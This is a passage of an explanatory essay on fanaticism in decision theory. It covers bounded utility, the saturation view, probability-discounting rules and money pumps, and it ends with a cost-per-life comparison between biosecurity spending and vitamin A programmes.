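Here *v* is the value of a good outcome and *u* is its utility. Both are zero for extinction, and no outcome, however good, reaches a utility of 1. The choice of unit determines how soon the curve flattens, because an outcome worth one unit has a utility of ½. The dying woman who refused the devil's seventh trade had a curve of this kind, with a unit of 1,000 years. For bad outcomes, where *v* is negative, the formula *v*/(1 − *v*) keeps utility above −1.

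In Tarsney's choice between a guaranteed good future and a one-in-a-googol gamble, suppose the guaranteed future is worth one unit, which has a utility of 0.5. The prize has a utility below 1 however large it is, so the gamble has an expected utility below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and someone with this curve refuses it. She would also refuse gambles with far better odds. If her guaranteed future has utility *u*, she refuses any gamble that has a chance of *u* or less of succeeding and otherwise ends in extinction.

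| Value of the guaranteed future | Its utility | She refuses any prize at this chance or lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | about 1% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 999,999 | 0.999999 | 99.9999% |

The protection is strongest for people who have the most to lose. But in the last row, she refuses a one-in-a-million risk no matter how large the improvement.

### Limited goodness or limited weight

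Someone with this curve may think that goodness itself has a ceiling, so that beyond some point extra happy lives barely improve the world. Or she may limit only the weight she gives to goodness in risky choices. Either way, she might refuse the same gambles.

Beckstead and Thomas think an upper limit on goodness is the more natural explanation for refusing the devil's offer. If the next prize is hardly any better, it obviously isn't worth a risk, whereas it is stranger to call a prize vastly better and still refuse to risk anything for it.

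They add that a ceiling on weight makes sense only under some theories of risk. In expected utility theory, the shape of a person's utility curve reflects her caution, so extreme caution can produce a ceiling. The philosopher Lara Buchak's rival theory uses one function for how good outcomes are and a separate one, which reflects caution, for how much each probability counts. A cautious person might square the probability of winning, so that one in a million counts as one in a trillion. She would still take the gamble if the prize were more than a trillion times as good as the safe option. Caution alone therefore doesn't prevent fanaticism under Buchak's theory, and anyone who wants a ceiling has to defend it as a claim about how good outcomes can be.

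Some philosophers doubt that limiting the weight of goodness differs from limiting goodness itself, because they think "how much better" has a clear meaning only in terms of gambles. "No Easy Eutopia" (Moorhouse and MacAskill 2025), an essay in *Better Futures*, measures value this way. It defines a future as half as good as the best one humanity could feasibly reach if it is exactly as good as a fifty-fifty gamble between that best future and extinction. On this definition, limiting the weight of goodness also limits goodness.

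### Why goodness might run out

*The Saturation View* (2026), a Forethought draft that grew out of joint work by William MacAskill and Tarsney, gives one justification for an upper limit on value. The argument starts from the intuition that a universe of endless copies of one excellent life would be worse than a universe of varied lives that were nearly as good.

We can picture every possible kind of experience as a point on a colour wheel with tiny lights above it. Each happy experience brightens its own point and those around it, but each similar experience adds less light than the last, and no point can exceed a certain brightness. A world's value is the total brightness of the wheel. In a toy version with nine regions, where each region's brightness follows the formula *x*/(*x* + 1), endless copies of one life never bring the total above 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

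If the prize is a populated world, the devil's victim should therefore stop once ten times as much happiness would only add near-copies of experiences the world already has in abundance. But there is an upper limit on value only if the whole wheel has a limited size, and Forethought leaves open whether to argue for this size limit independently or accept it because it leads to attractive conclusions. Someone who accepts it mainly because it avoids fanaticism can't use it as independent evidence against fanaticism.

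Replying to critics in *The Saturation View*, MacAskill discusses Elliott Thornley's objection that moving from the universe of copies to the varied one makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better. MacAskill answers that most of us would choose a varied life over one that endlessly repeated its best moment, even though some moments of the varied life are worse. This answer helps only if people are related to the universe as moments are to a life, which many opponents of utilitarianism deny.

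### Historians who cannot be certain

An upper limit on value also makes some long shots the better choice. In a case Beckstead and Thomas call Lingering Doubt, everyone in Utopia has an extremely good life and, according to well-documented histories, so did people in the past. But the historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that an earlier generation falsified the records to hide a terrible past. Utopia has to choose between two policies. One gives everyone alive a modest benefit if the histories are true. The other gives a similar benefit to only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

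Suppose the world's total value, past included, is 999,999 units if the histories are true and one unit if they are false, and historians give the conspiracy theory one chance in 10,000. Near a value of *v*, the curve's slope is 1/(1 + *v*)², so a small benefit adds 250 billion times as much utility if the past was terrible as it does if the past was good. Even after allowing for the odds, helping 500 people if the conspiracy theory is true is better than helping ten billion people if it is false.

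The policy does nothing for the victims of the terrible past, though a defender might say that it makes sense to give priority to a world that has gone badly. The people it helps live in Utopia and are no worse off than the billions it does not help. The policy ranks higher only because a past that nobody can change affects how much present benefits count, as ancient Egypt did in Wilkinson's objection. A civilization that followed this reasoning could neglect its own people because of a terrible past that its historians think almost certainly never happened.

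### One second of misery

The next problem doesn't involve small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a choice between two gambles on one toss of a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | one hour of misery |
| Option B | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | one hour and one second of misery |

If 10¹⁰ years is already close enough to the ceiling, the other 70 orders of magnitude add less utility than the extra second of misery takes away, so Option A is better. Whether 10¹⁰ years is close enough depends on the curve. If a second of misery is as bad as a second of happiness is good, it is close enough with a unit of ten years but not with a unit of 1,000 years. Every curve with a ceiling has a point beyond which Option A is better, and with the larger unit that point is about 32 trillion years.

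A defender could reply that when a prize is already enormous, even a slightly lower chance of winning it is a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas answer with a prize that is unlikely to begin with. A raffle has a 10% chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 people. Engineers can modify the machine to save 10,000, but it will then malfunction one time in 100 and save only 999. Each further modification multiplies the larger number by ten and lowers the smaller one by one. After 1,000 modifications, the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people, but a malfunctioning machine saves nobody.

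Each modification looks like an obvious improvement. But suppose a rescuer's unit is one life, so that saving 1,000 people already gives 99.9% of the maximum utility. She accepts the first five modifications and refuses the sixth, which would save a billion people instead of 100 million if the machine worked, but 994 instead of 995 if it malfunctioned. The overall chance of a malfunction is one in 1,000. A larger unit would make her more reasonable here, but the same problem would recur with larger numbers.

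### Stopping at the first few stars

A civilization could waste most of its future through this kind of caution. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in our solar system, where a hundred billion people at a time live happily and freely, at peace and with very little suffering. If a utopia like this around one star is worth one unit, ninety-nine of them have a utility of 0.99, and the rest of the roughly 10²² stars we could ever affect can add no more than 0.01. Because the curve never stops rising, the civilization would still settle those stars if doing so had no downside, but it would refuse if the attempt carried a 1% risk of extinction. With a million utopias, it would refuse even a one-in-a-million risk.

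Someone who thinks value rises in proportion to resources sees this restraint as an almost total loss. There are about 20 billion galaxies within reach, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about a 20-billionth of what was possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses of resources to be far better than almost all others, so to achieve even that, the society would have to use its resources in very nearly the best way. They point out that on this view, a 0.001% chance of a nearly ideal future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Taking that gamble could still be wrong for other reasons.

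An upper limit on value might seem to make a very good future much easier to reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one, and they ask what it would take to reach that threshold under different views of value.

| View of value | What a mostly great future needs |
|---|---|
| No ceiling, value proportional to resources | Most reachable resources, in almost exactly the best use |
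| Ceiling on the value of the whole universe | The same in practice |
| Low ceiling on humanity's contribution, good and bad capped separately | A modest amount of good and almost nothing bad |
| Low ceiling on humanity's contribution, bad subtracted from good first | A modest surplus of good |

The second row is true because the universe is probably so large that humanity can change its total value only very slightly, and a smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch. A ceiling on the value of the whole universe would therefore give little protection, since a civilization that applied it would still rank almost any gamble within its reach by expected value, including the 0.001% one. To protect the common-sense utopia, the ceiling has to be low and apply only to the difference humanity makes. But Moorhouse and MacAskill note that such a view can rank a prospect above one that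 stochastically dominates it.

In the third row, a little evil can cancel a great deal of good. If a utopia around one star gets at least halfway to the upper limit on value, then an equally bad society around one star gets at least halfway to the lower limit. A civilization that filled 10²² stars with happiness and one star with misery would therefore lose half its value. This would give a small civilization without such evil another reason never to expand.

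Subtracting the bad from the good first avoids this but has a strange result. A million galaxies of misery, balanced exactly by enough galaxies of happiness, would be as bad as extinction, and adding one utopia around one more star would make the whole future mostly great. If value also has no lower limit, a small chance of a terrible future can make extinction look better than survival. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore doubt that a mostly great future is an easy target on any plausible view. It isn't easy on the saturation view either. MacAskill points out that a joyful future with a great variety of human-like lives might still cover only a small part of the colour wheel.

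A civilization could be unsure whether there is a ceiling on value. In an example from the essay, someone gives equal credence to a view with no limits, one with a ceiling and a floor, and one with only a ceiling. She sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on each view. The common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the first view and 0.8 on the other two, for an average of about 0.53. She would therefore give it up for a 54% chance of the best future, but not for the tiny chances that would be enough on the unlimited view.

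This seemingly sensible compromise uses a scale that depends on how large the universe is. In the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the part of it we can affect is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using this scale would have had to give the unlimited view less than a billionth of its former weight in familiar choices. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that absurd, since discovering a bigger universe is no evidence against the unlimited view.

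### Tiny cuts in the risk of extinction

Tarsney shows that an ordinary bounded utility function can still give great importance to tiny changes in probability when the future is likely to go very well. Suppose one unit of value is ten billion good lives. Humanity has a 99.9% chance of a future worth a million units and a 0.1% chance of dying out early and achieving nothing. A government can either save 1,000 lives for certain or lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion.

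1. If humanity survives, the 1,000 lives add almost nothing, because the world is already so close to the ceiling.
2. If humanity dies out, they add about 10⁻⁷ to utility, since the curve is steep near zero. But the chance of that is one in 1,000, so their expected contribution is about 10⁻¹⁰.
3. Lowering the risk moves a probability of 10⁻⁹ from a utility of zero to a utility of nearly 1, which adds about 10⁻⁹.

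The cut in risk is therefore about ten times as valuable. If the original risk were only one in a million, a cut of one in a trillion would be worth more than saving the 1,000 people. Expected-value reasoning would favour even smaller cuts, so the ceiling has some effect. But it does much more to prevent a desperate gamble with a good future than to stop tiny improvements in that future's chances from taking priority over helping people alive now.

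The function could avoid this by letting some outcomes reach the maximum. A large enough benefit would then raise any world to the maximum, and no small change in probability could do better. But someone with this function would have to be indifferent to any improvement in a maximal world, even one that made everyone in it happier without making anything else worse. Tarsney finds this quite implausible.

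### A floor under suffering

If utility has a lower limit as well as an upper one, additional suffering counts for less and less in a world that already contains a lot of it. Forethought calls this the cheap suffering problem. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or to contain an enormous amount of suffering. Someone can do nothing, or choose a policy that adds one barely happy life if the universe is empty and a trillion miserable lives if it isn't. If there is enough suffering in the second case, the trillion lives hardly lower utility, and on this view she should choose the policy.

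Removing the floor makes every miserable life count in full, but it brings back fanaticism about harms. A civilization might then choose guaranteed suffering over a gamble almost sure to lead to a blissful utopia. In his draft, MacAskill proposes a very low floor, so that additional suffering counts for little only when there are astronomical numbers of near-copies of it. But he concedes that very bad worlds provide the strongest argument against the view.

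### Paying for the limit in ordinary choices

Ord objects that a ceiling changes our values even in finite cases. This is clearest when the ceiling is on goodness itself, because someone who accepts it can no longer say that creating a happy life is equally good however many other happy lives there will be. She can still say this if she limits only the weight she gives to goodness in risky choices. But she must then refuse the sixth modification to the raffle machine while admitting that saving a billion people is ten times as good as saving 100 million.

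A different curve can reduce the effect on ordinary choices. Forethought suggests *x*/(1 + *x*ᵏ)^(1/*k*), which stays almost straight for longer when *k* is larger. With *k* = 10, the curve differs from a straight line by about one part in 10,000 halfway to the ceiling. However, it then flattens much faster. Under the simple formula, a civilization with ten units would refuse a 10% risk of extinction however large the prize, but it would probably accept a 1% risk for a large enough one. Under the new formula, it would refuse a risk of one in 50 billion for any prize.

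Ord's hyperreal sums may make a ceiling on value unnecessary for comparing infinite expected values, but fanatics can still be money-pumped. On Ord's theory, the St Petersburg game is worth more than any prize it can give, so a fanatic would swap whatever she had won for another game. A ceiling prevents this. If a person with a ceiling uses one life as her unit, she values Tarsney's Green game at about six lives saved for certain, so when Better Blue saves 105, she keeps that result instead of swapping it for Green.

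## A one-in-a-million cut-off and other ways of discounting long shots

A civilization could ignore very unlikely possibilities, such as those with a probability below one in a million, instead of limiting how much a prize can count. It would then refuse to stake a good future on one chance in a googol, but it could still hold that the trillionth happy life is worth as much as the first.

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) shows the appeal of such a rule with a story. Satan offers Pascal a toss of a biased coin. If it lands heads, Satan will create an enormous number of happy planets, but if it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years. Satan will repeat the offer every fifty years, about 20 million times in all. The chance that the coin ever lands heads is far below one in a googolplex, but the prize is large enough to compensate, so Pascal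 accepts each time and humanity almost certainly spends the next billion years in agony. With a cut-off, Pascal would refuse, even if he considered all 20 million offers together. Kosonen uses the story against the argument that maximizing expected utility works best in the long run, because another policy almost certainly works better here.

### From Bernoulli's letter to recent defences

The idea is as old as the St Petersburg game. In a 1714 letter to the mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested that very improbable cases "must be neglected and assumed to be zero". In the version where each result adds half a ducat to the expected winnings, a player with a one-in-a-million cut-off ignores everything after the nineteenth toss, so the game is worth 9.5 ducats to him. In 1777, the naturalist Buffon proposed a cut-off of one in 10,000, because a 56-year-old man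 has roughly that chance of dying within a day and does not worry about it. Menger, who showed how to restore the paradox with larger prizes, also preferred a form of discounting to a ceiling on utility. Regulators use a similar idea when they disregard *de minimis* risks, though usually as a practical shortcut rather than a principle of rationality.

Nicholas Smith revived the idea in 2014, arguing that a rational person may ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes but doesn't have to. He reasons that no practical activity demands infinite precision, so decisions should have some tolerance, just as measurements do. Bradley Monton, who named the view Nicolausian discounting in 2019, defends it largely as a way to avoid fanaticism.

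Smith's reason is the more useful of the two against a fanatic because it doesn't depend on any dislike of fanaticism. But engineers choose a tolerance according to what would happen if a part were slightly too large, so they allow less error in an aircraft than in a garden gate. A fanatic can likewise insist on more precision about probabilities when more lives are at stake.

### Splitting an outcome until it disappears

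Suppose the chance of a devastating flood this century is 10%. A civilization that lists "a flood" as one possible outcome will build a barrier. But a century has about 876,600 hours, and if the civilization lists a flood in each hour as a separate outcome, each has a chance of about one in 8.8 million. All of these are below the one-in-a-million cut-off, so the civilization doesn't build the barrier, even though only its description of the danger has changed.

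Beckstead and Thomas raise this problem for the devil's offers. If the devil offers ten years of happy life with a probability of one half, those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each very improbable. Sometimes every outcome is negligible from the start. If a random process gives someone between zero and one year of life, each exact length has a probability of zero, and she can't ignore them all.

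More careful cut-offs have similar problems. One rule ignores any outcome that is at least a million times less likely than the most likely one. Each hourly flood is nearly eight million times less likely than no flood, so the civilization still doesn't build the barrier. Another rule ignores the least likely outcomes until their probabilities add up to one in a million. Under this rule the civilization builds the barrier, but the result can still depend on how the outcomes are described. Suppose an accident has a chance of 0.9 in a million. If everything else counts as one outcome, the accident is the least likely and is ignored. If the civilization divides everything else into outcomes with a chance of one in a billion each, it ignores a thousand of those and still counts the accident.

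A simple cut-off can also make people indifferent to free benefits. If two hospitals are identical except that one also has a one-in-two-million chance of discovering a cure for cancer, that one is clearly better, but someone who gives the chance no weight sees no difference between them. Monton suggests breaking such ties in favor of the option that is at least as good in every case and better in some. Beckstead and Thomas reply that this doesn't help when one option is almost, but not quite, at least as good in every case. If the flood barrier costs each household a penny, the options aren't tied, and a civilization that ignores each hour's small chance of a flood still won't pay for it.

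### Ignored risks that add up

Small risks accumulate even if everyone agrees on how to list the outcomes. Suppose a civilization takes a million shortcuts, each of which saves a little work and has an independent chance of disaster just under one in a million. It ignores each risk because it falls below the cut-off. The chance of at least one disaster is about 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. At a thousand shortcuts a day, the civilization would reach a million in less than three years. Tarsney cites a 2020 paper by Lundgren and Stefánsson for this long-run objection.

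Ignored opportunities add up in the same way. If a society turns down ten million research projects, each with an independent one-in-two-million chance of curing a major disease, it gives up five cures on average and a 99.3% chance of at least one.

A defender can apply the cut-off to whole policies instead of single acts. A policy of taking every shortcut has a 63% chance of disaster, which is too high to ignore. But it isn't clear which acts belong to the same policy. If a million households each take one shortcut in a generation, no household reaches the cut-off, but together they are very likely to cause a disaster. Kosonen discusses these conflicts as each-we dilemmas, in which the group does worse because every person follows the rule. One possible solution is for people to consider the difference they make together, though Kosonen finds problems with that too.

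### Trimming the best and worst extremes

Beckstead and Thomas formulate a more defensible version, *tail discounting*, without endorsing it. It ignores outcomes because they are unusually good or bad for the option in question, and not because each is improbable by itself:

1. Choose a threshold, such as one in a million, and rank each option's possible outcomes from worst to best.
2. Put an outcome in the lower tail if the chance of getting it or something worse is below the threshold. Put it in the upper tail if the chance of getting it or something better is below the threshold. An outcome that straddles the edge belongs partly to the tail.
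3. Compare the options by their expected value without the tails.
4. If they tie, use the tails to decide.

This solves the flood problem because the floods stay at the bad end of the ranking even when they are described in more detail. Together they still make up 10% of the probability, and only the worst one-in-a-million slice drops out. The last step also ranks the hospital that might cure cancer above the other one.

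The table compares the two kinds of discounting for a gamble that saves a trillion people if it succeeds and nobody if it fails. The last three columns give close approximations of how many lives saved for certain would be equally good.

| Chance of success | Expected value | Simple cut-off | Tail discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 in a million | 999,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.001 in a million | 1,001,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |
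| 1.002 in a million | 1,002,000 | 1,002,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 in a million | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

With a simple cut-off, the gamble's value jumps from zero to a million lives at the threshold. If its chance of success is exactly one in a million, it is better than saving 1,000 people for certain, but an extra one-in-a-googol risk of failure makes it worthless. This violates Continuity, an axiom of expected utility theory which implies that a small enough risk of something worse never reverses a preference.

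Tail discounting removes the jump, but it still treats similar probabilities very differently. Raising the chance from 1.001 to 1.002 in a million doubles the gamble's value, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.999 in a million matters only as a tie-breaker. Beckstead and Thomas consider this an especially extreme and implausible form of timidity.

A threshold doesn't stop gambles just above it, as the devil's trades showed. The choice is again between a guaranteed future of 5 × 10¹⁶ lives and a gamble, this time with a 1.001-in-a-million chance of a better future and otherwise extinction. Under tail discounting, the gamble is better if its prize exceeds about 5 × 10²⁵ lives. Bostrom estimated at least 10⁵² lives for an interstellar civilization. So a civilization that adopted this rule to avoid fanaticism could still accept a gamble that it would lose about 999,999 times in a million. A higher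 threshold would prevent this bet, but the civilization would then also ignore larger risks of disaster.

### Paying for a promise it could keep for free

Discounting also makes people vulnerable to money pumps. The most serious one exploits a violation of Independence, the axiom that if one prospect is better than another, it remains better when each has the same chance of going ahead and both otherwise lead to the same result.

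Suppose a council uses tail discounting with a threshold of one in a million. It will receive funding only if two fair coins both land heads. With the funding, it could open a clinic that is certain to save 1,000 people, or pay for research with a two-in-a-million chance of saving a trillion.

1. Before the tosses, the research has only a one-in-two-million chance of succeeding, because the funding may never arrive. The council ignores that chance and wants the clinic, which has a 25% chance of saving 1,000 people.
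2. The council knows that if the funding arrives, the research will have a two-in-a-million chance. After trimming the tail, it will then value the research at about a million lives and choose it over the clinic.
3. Someone offers to bind the council to the clinic in advance, at a cost of ten lives. The council accepts, because a 25% chance of saving 1,000 people is well worth that cost.

The council could have had the same chance of opening the clinic without losing ten lives if it had waited for the tosses and then chosen the clinic. This money pump, unlike the one against fanatics, doesn't require a game with infinitely many prizes.

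Kosonen examines several replies. An agent that discounts small probabilities could save the ten lives by choosing resolutely, but resolute choice has the same weakness here as it had for fanatics. If the agent instead chose myopically, without considering what it would do later, it would save the ten lives but end up paying for research it had thought worthless at the start. Kosonen also considers rules requiring people to regulate their own later choices, and a second money pump based on Continuity. Kosonen concludes that the Independence pump is a difficult challenge for anyone who discounts small probabilities.

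A threshold causes trouble for a civilization because a project's chance of success changes over time. A project may start below the threshold and rise above it after a few lucky results. One generation might therefore spend heavily to stop its descendants from pursuing a long shot, even though both generations have the same values and agree about the facts.

### Caution that never reaches zero

Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, allows for caution about unlikely prizes without a threshold. To value an option, one starts with the utility of its worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. Someone with *r*(*p*) = *p* maximizes expected utility, while the cautious person who squares probabilities has *r*(*p*) = *p*².

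Caution alone doesn't prevent fanaticism. In Buchak's theory, if getting nothing has a utility of zero, a chance *p* of a prize *y* is worth *r*(*p*) × *u*(*y*). The theory requires *r* to increase from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1, so *r*(*p*) is above zero for any *p* above zero. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, if utility has no upper limit, a large enough prize will therefore make *r*(*p*) × *u*(*y*) exceed the utility of any given sure gain.

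Greater caution only increases the prize needed to justify a long shot. With the extreme function *r*(*p*) = *e*^(1 − 1/*p*), a one-in-a-million chance gets a weight of about one in 10⁴³⁴²⁹⁴. If utility is proportional to lives, someone using this function would still give up saving ten lives for certain in exchange for a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than 10⁴³⁴²⁹⁵.

To stop fanaticism without limiting utility, a function that weights probabilities has to treat small ones as zero, or as infinitely close to it. Tail discounting does this. Beckstead and Thomas show that it is an extreme version of Buchak's approach, so some of the arguments for her theory also support it. However, it isn't cautious in the ordinary sense. Someone who squares probabilities treats a 1% risk of losing everything as nearly 2%, whereas tail discounting ignores a one-in-two-million risk of losing everything,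 except to break ties.

### Small shifts between likely outcomes

A threshold has no effect if all the outcomes are likely. Suppose a society has about an even chance of reaching a utopia worth ten million units of value, and otherwise gets nothing. It can either gain one extra unit for certain or raise the chance of the utopia by two in ten million. The second option ranks higher because it adds two units of expected value, and it still ranks higher under tail discounting because trimming both ends of the distribution barely changes the comparison. Tarsney thinks anyone who finds ordinary long shots absurd will have the same reaction here, and that real choices are nearly always of this kind. Bounded utility doesn't always prevent such choices either.

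Tarsney therefore considers a fully general ban on fanaticism. It requires that there be some improvement large enough, and some probability small enough, that a rational person always prefers the sure improvement to moving that much probability from any outcome to a better one. The trouble with such a ban is that it leads to preferences that go in a circle. A case with three equally likely states gives the idea:

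| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second option | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Third option | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Moving from the first option to the second improves the outcome by 1 in two states and worsens it by 2 in one. The same is true of moving from the second to the third, and from the third back to the first. Someone who always accepts a larger loss in one state in exchange for a smaller gain in most states will cycle through the three options forever.

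This small case isn't yet an argument against the ban. One in three is not a small probability, and a person who cares only about the chances of each result can say that the three options are equally good, since each offers an equal chance of 1, 2 or 3. Tarsney's proof avoids both problems. With only four states, it looks like this, where each number shows how many improvements an outcome contains:

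| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each step adds one improvement in every state but takes five away in one of them. If the ban covers shifts of one in a million, the proof needs a million equally likely states and a million steps. Each step then adds one improvement in every state and takes away 1,000,001 in a single state. Under the ban, every step is for the better. But the first option guarantees 1,000,001 improvements and the last only 1,000,000, so the first is better.

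Apart from the ban, the proof assumes only that every outcome could be better, that we should prefer a better outcome for certain to a worse one for certain, and that rational preferences don't form a circle. It doesn't assume expected-value reasoning, or even that we can measure how much better one outcome is than another. The proof resembles the example of the million shortcuts, but those disasters were independent and could overlap, so the chance of at least one was only 63%. In Tarsney's series, each loss occurs in a different state, so together they make an overall loss certain.

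### Living with the circle

*Quantile discounting*, which Tarsney considers the most natural way to satisfy the general ban, allows the circle. It compares two options percentile by percentile, from their worst results through their medians to their best. An option is better if it is ahead everywhere except in a part of the range narrower than some threshold, however far behind it is there. In the utopia case, the sure unit is ahead everywhere except in two ten-millionths of the range, so the society takes it.

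In the table with four states, each option from B to E is ahead of the one before it over three quarters of the range. With a threshold just above one quarter, each is therefore better than the one before it, but A is ahead of E over the whole range.

Such circles can be very long. Tarsney notes that someone who ignores only differences smaller than one in 10¹⁵ need not have any circle with fewer than 10¹⁵ steps. At one trade a second, a circle of that length would take about 32 million years to complete. This protects a person well, but it is less protection for a civilization that hopes to last hundreds of millions of years and makes many choices at once. Tarsney does not completely rule out accepting the circle, but considers it a serious drawback.

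Someone who can rank every pair of options and has transitive preferences must resist at least one step in the series. At that step, she prefers a small shift in probability to a sure improvement. Tarsney describes this preference as a weak form of fanaticism. It is much weaker than the usual kind, and people with bounded utility already accept it.

Tarsney prefers to leave some pairs of options unranked. A person might begin with no preferences about the million-step series except that the first option is better than the last. Whenever she trades one option for another, she adopts a preference for the new one and keeps it. She can make 999,999 trades but must refuse the final one, because by then she ranks her current option at least as high as the first, which she ranks above the last.

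This saves her from a certain loss. But the option she is left with contains 999,999 improvements in every state except one, so she is almost certain to finish two improvements below where she began. She would almost certainly have done slightly better by completing the circle. Tarsney grants that going this far may be unreasonable, though not obviously irrational. A sensible person would stop much earlier, but consistency alone doesn't determine where.

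### The recent case for the opponents

Opponents of fanaticism do not have to accept the general ban, and some use no threshold. Bottomley and Williamson (2024) note in *On the Offense against Fanaticism* that an opponent can deny that a large enough prize always makes up for a slight loss of probability, and so refuse one of the devil's trades. She can also escape Wilkinson's dilemma by rejecting Scale Independence, as people with bounded utility already do.

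These replies avoid Tarsney's circle, as long as they don't require people to prefer every sure improvement to every small shift. But like bounded utility, they need a reason to be so cautious about large prizes.

Frank Hong explores a "knowledge-first" decision theory, in which people ignore what they know will not happen instead of everything below a certain probability. This seems closer to how people dismiss Pascal's mugger. They think they know he is lying, so they don't compare his chance of being a magician with a threshold. The theory also allows a society to take an improbable danger seriously unless the society knows it is safe.

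What people know is less clear when the odds are explicit. If a society knows, for each hour of the century, that no flood will come in that hour, it can apparently combine these facts and conclude that no flood will come all century. If an hourly chance of one in 8.8 million is too high for such knowledge, defenders of the theory need to explain what makes a long shot different, and they can't rely on its lower probability alone without bringing back a threshold.

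Discounting may also help outside the debate about fanaticism. Kosonen argues that it offers a way to resist the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Kowalczyk, who defends a fanaticism limited to rescuing people, argues that it is compatible with some forms of discounting.

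## Spending to prevent extinction as a real long shot

A donor who wants to save lives can pay for vitamin A supplements for children in poor countries, which reliably prevent some deaths. Or she can help pay for defences against an engineered pandemic, though her money will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives. A rule of ignoring outcomes with less than a one-in-a-million chance doesn't settle her choice, because extinction and survival are both much more likely than that, and her money only shifts the odds between them.

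### Four lives per dollar

Tarsney estimates what the pandemic defences are worth, using figures meant to be cautious:

1. Suppose the risk of human extinction this century is 1%, and a tenth of that risk comes from biotechnology. The risk from biotechnology is then one in 1,000.
2. Spending $250 billion on biosecurity would cut that risk by 1% of its size, which lowers the total risk of extinction by one in 100,000.
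3. If every dollar does equally well, each one lowers the risk by about 4 in 10¹⁷.
4. If humanity survives, ten billion people could live in each century for the next billion years, or 10¹⁷ people in all. Each dollar therefore saves about four lives in expectation.

In January 2025, the best health programme GiveWell had evaluated, a vitamin A programme, saved a life for about $3,500. On these figures, biosecurity does about 14,000 times as much good per dollar. But if health programmes could use $250 billion at the same cost per life, they would save about 71 million people. Spending that money on biosecurity instead would give a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction.

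The inputs are rough, and most are old. The 1% figure comes from a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues. It is the median answer of 89 "superforecasters", people with good records on short-term questions. The 80 subject experts still gave a median of 6% after the two groups had exchanged arguments. The biosecurity figure comes from a 2017 paper by Millett and Snyder-Beattie. It predates the Covid-19 pandemic and recent advances in AI, which could change both the danger and the cost of defending against it.

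Other estimates are more favourable. In 2017, Benjamin Todd guessed that $100 billion could lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post by the philosopher David Thorstad on the blog Reflective Altruism, quotes Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill as suggesting that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would have at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI.

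| Estimate | Fall in risk per dollar | Expected lives per dollar, with 10¹⁷ at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Tarsney's cautious figures | 4 in 10¹⁷ | 4 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, for AI | 1 in 10¹⁴ | 1,000 |
| Todd | 1 in 10¹³ | 10,000 |

These estimates differ by a factor of 2,500, but even the lowest is far above the health programme's 0.0003 lives per dollar. The number of future lives matters more than the choice of estimate. On the cautious figures, biosecurity is better value only if survival is worth more than about seven trillion lives, equivalent to 700 centuries with ten billion lives in each.

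### If the danger never passes

Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that estimates like these overstate the value of survival. He objects that they often confuse the risk in one period with the total risk over all time, ignore the risks that will remain in later centuries, and neglect how populations change.

A programme that prevents extinction this century doesn't prevent it in the next. For humanity to have even a 1% chance of lasting a billion years, the average risk per century would have to stay below about one in two million. If the risk stays at 1% per century instead, humanity can expect only about 99 centuries after this one, or about 10¹² lives. On Tarsney's cautious figures for spending, biosecurity then costs about $25,000 per life saved, seven times as much as vitamin A supplementation.

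A higher risk of extinction makes the spending more effective but shortens the expected future. If the risk is one in six per century, and biotechnology still accounts for a tenth of it, the same $250 billion lowers the risk nearly 17 times as much, but humanity can expect only five more centuries. The cost per life is then about $30,000, slightly more than before.

Population matters just as much. If ten billion people were born in one century and births halved every century after that, only about ten billion more people would ever be born, even if humanity never suffered a catastrophe. Tarsney accepts that extreme estimates often come from simple models in which one event has the same predictable effect across vast areas of space and time.

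### A small credence in a vast future

The usual reply is that we may be living in a *time of perils*, when the risk of extinction is unusually high but will fall to a very low level once humanity is wiser, more technologically capable and spread across several planets. Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to give this hypothesis less than a 0.1% chance. If there is a 0.1% chance that survival leads to 10¹⁷ further lives, biosecurity costs about $250 per life and is again the better buy.

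So far, the argument depends on evidence. With 10¹⁷ lives at stake, the donor should choose biosecurity if she thinks the chance of a long, safe future is above about 1 in 14,000, and vitamin A if she thinks it is lower. Thorstad could reasonably hope to persuade her that it is lower.

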